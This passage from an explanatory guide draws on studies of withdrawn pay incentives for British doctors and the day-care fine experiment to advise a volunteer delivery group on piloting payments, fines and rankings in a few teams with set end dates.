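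When the British health service withdrew rewards from doctors, the median measure was 10.7 points below its expected level after one year and 12.8 points below after three. Ho and colleagues could compare the effects of introducing and withdrawing a reward for 14 groups of measures. Three years after each change, introducing the reward had added 1.4 points and withdrawing it had taken away 3.9.

Some of that loss may have been in paperwork rather than care. Scotland ended the scheme in 2016 while England kept it, and Morales and colleagues found that 12 of 16 measures fell in Scotland relative to England within a year. After three years, the largest drop was 40 percentage points, for ticking a box to confirm a mental health care plan. Flu vaccination showed no significant difference by then. Blood pressure control fell by 13 to 19 percentage points on the main measures, but patients without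 a recent reading counted as failures, so doctors may have been measuring less as well as treating less.

These findings may differ because the people had different habits to return to. Protecting a forest costs a landowner income, and a payment can make up for that without changing what the landowner thinks of the forest. The parents had an unwritten understanding with the teachers, and the fine replaced it with a price. Volunteers seem closer to the parents, since they also return largely because of an unwritten understanding. The evidence doesn't establish that ending a payment will drive volunteers away, but a group can't assume they will volunteer as they did before the payment began.

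### Which changes should start small

How small a scheme should start depends on what would remain after the group cancelled it.

| Change | What may remain after it ends | How to start |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the trip list or limiting notifications | Very little | With everyone, after a quick check |
| Paying for trips | Members who rely on the money, and the idea that a trip is worth $2 | In a few teams, with an end date |
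| Fining members for missed shifts | The idea that missing one costs a few dollars and nothing more | In one team, if at all |
| Publishing a ranking of members | Everyone's memory of who came last | In one team that agrees to it |
| Paying anyone who signs up online | Hundreds of accounts, and money the group can't recover | With a few accounts and a low spending limit |

When a payment starts, the organisers should announce its end date and explain its purpose, such as covering extra travel in winter. The day-care centres cancelled their fine without an explanation, and nobody knows whether one would have helped. After the last payment, the delivery group should keep counting trips and care in all ten teams for at least three months. The five unpaid teams should not start their own scheme until then, because the group still needs them for comparison.
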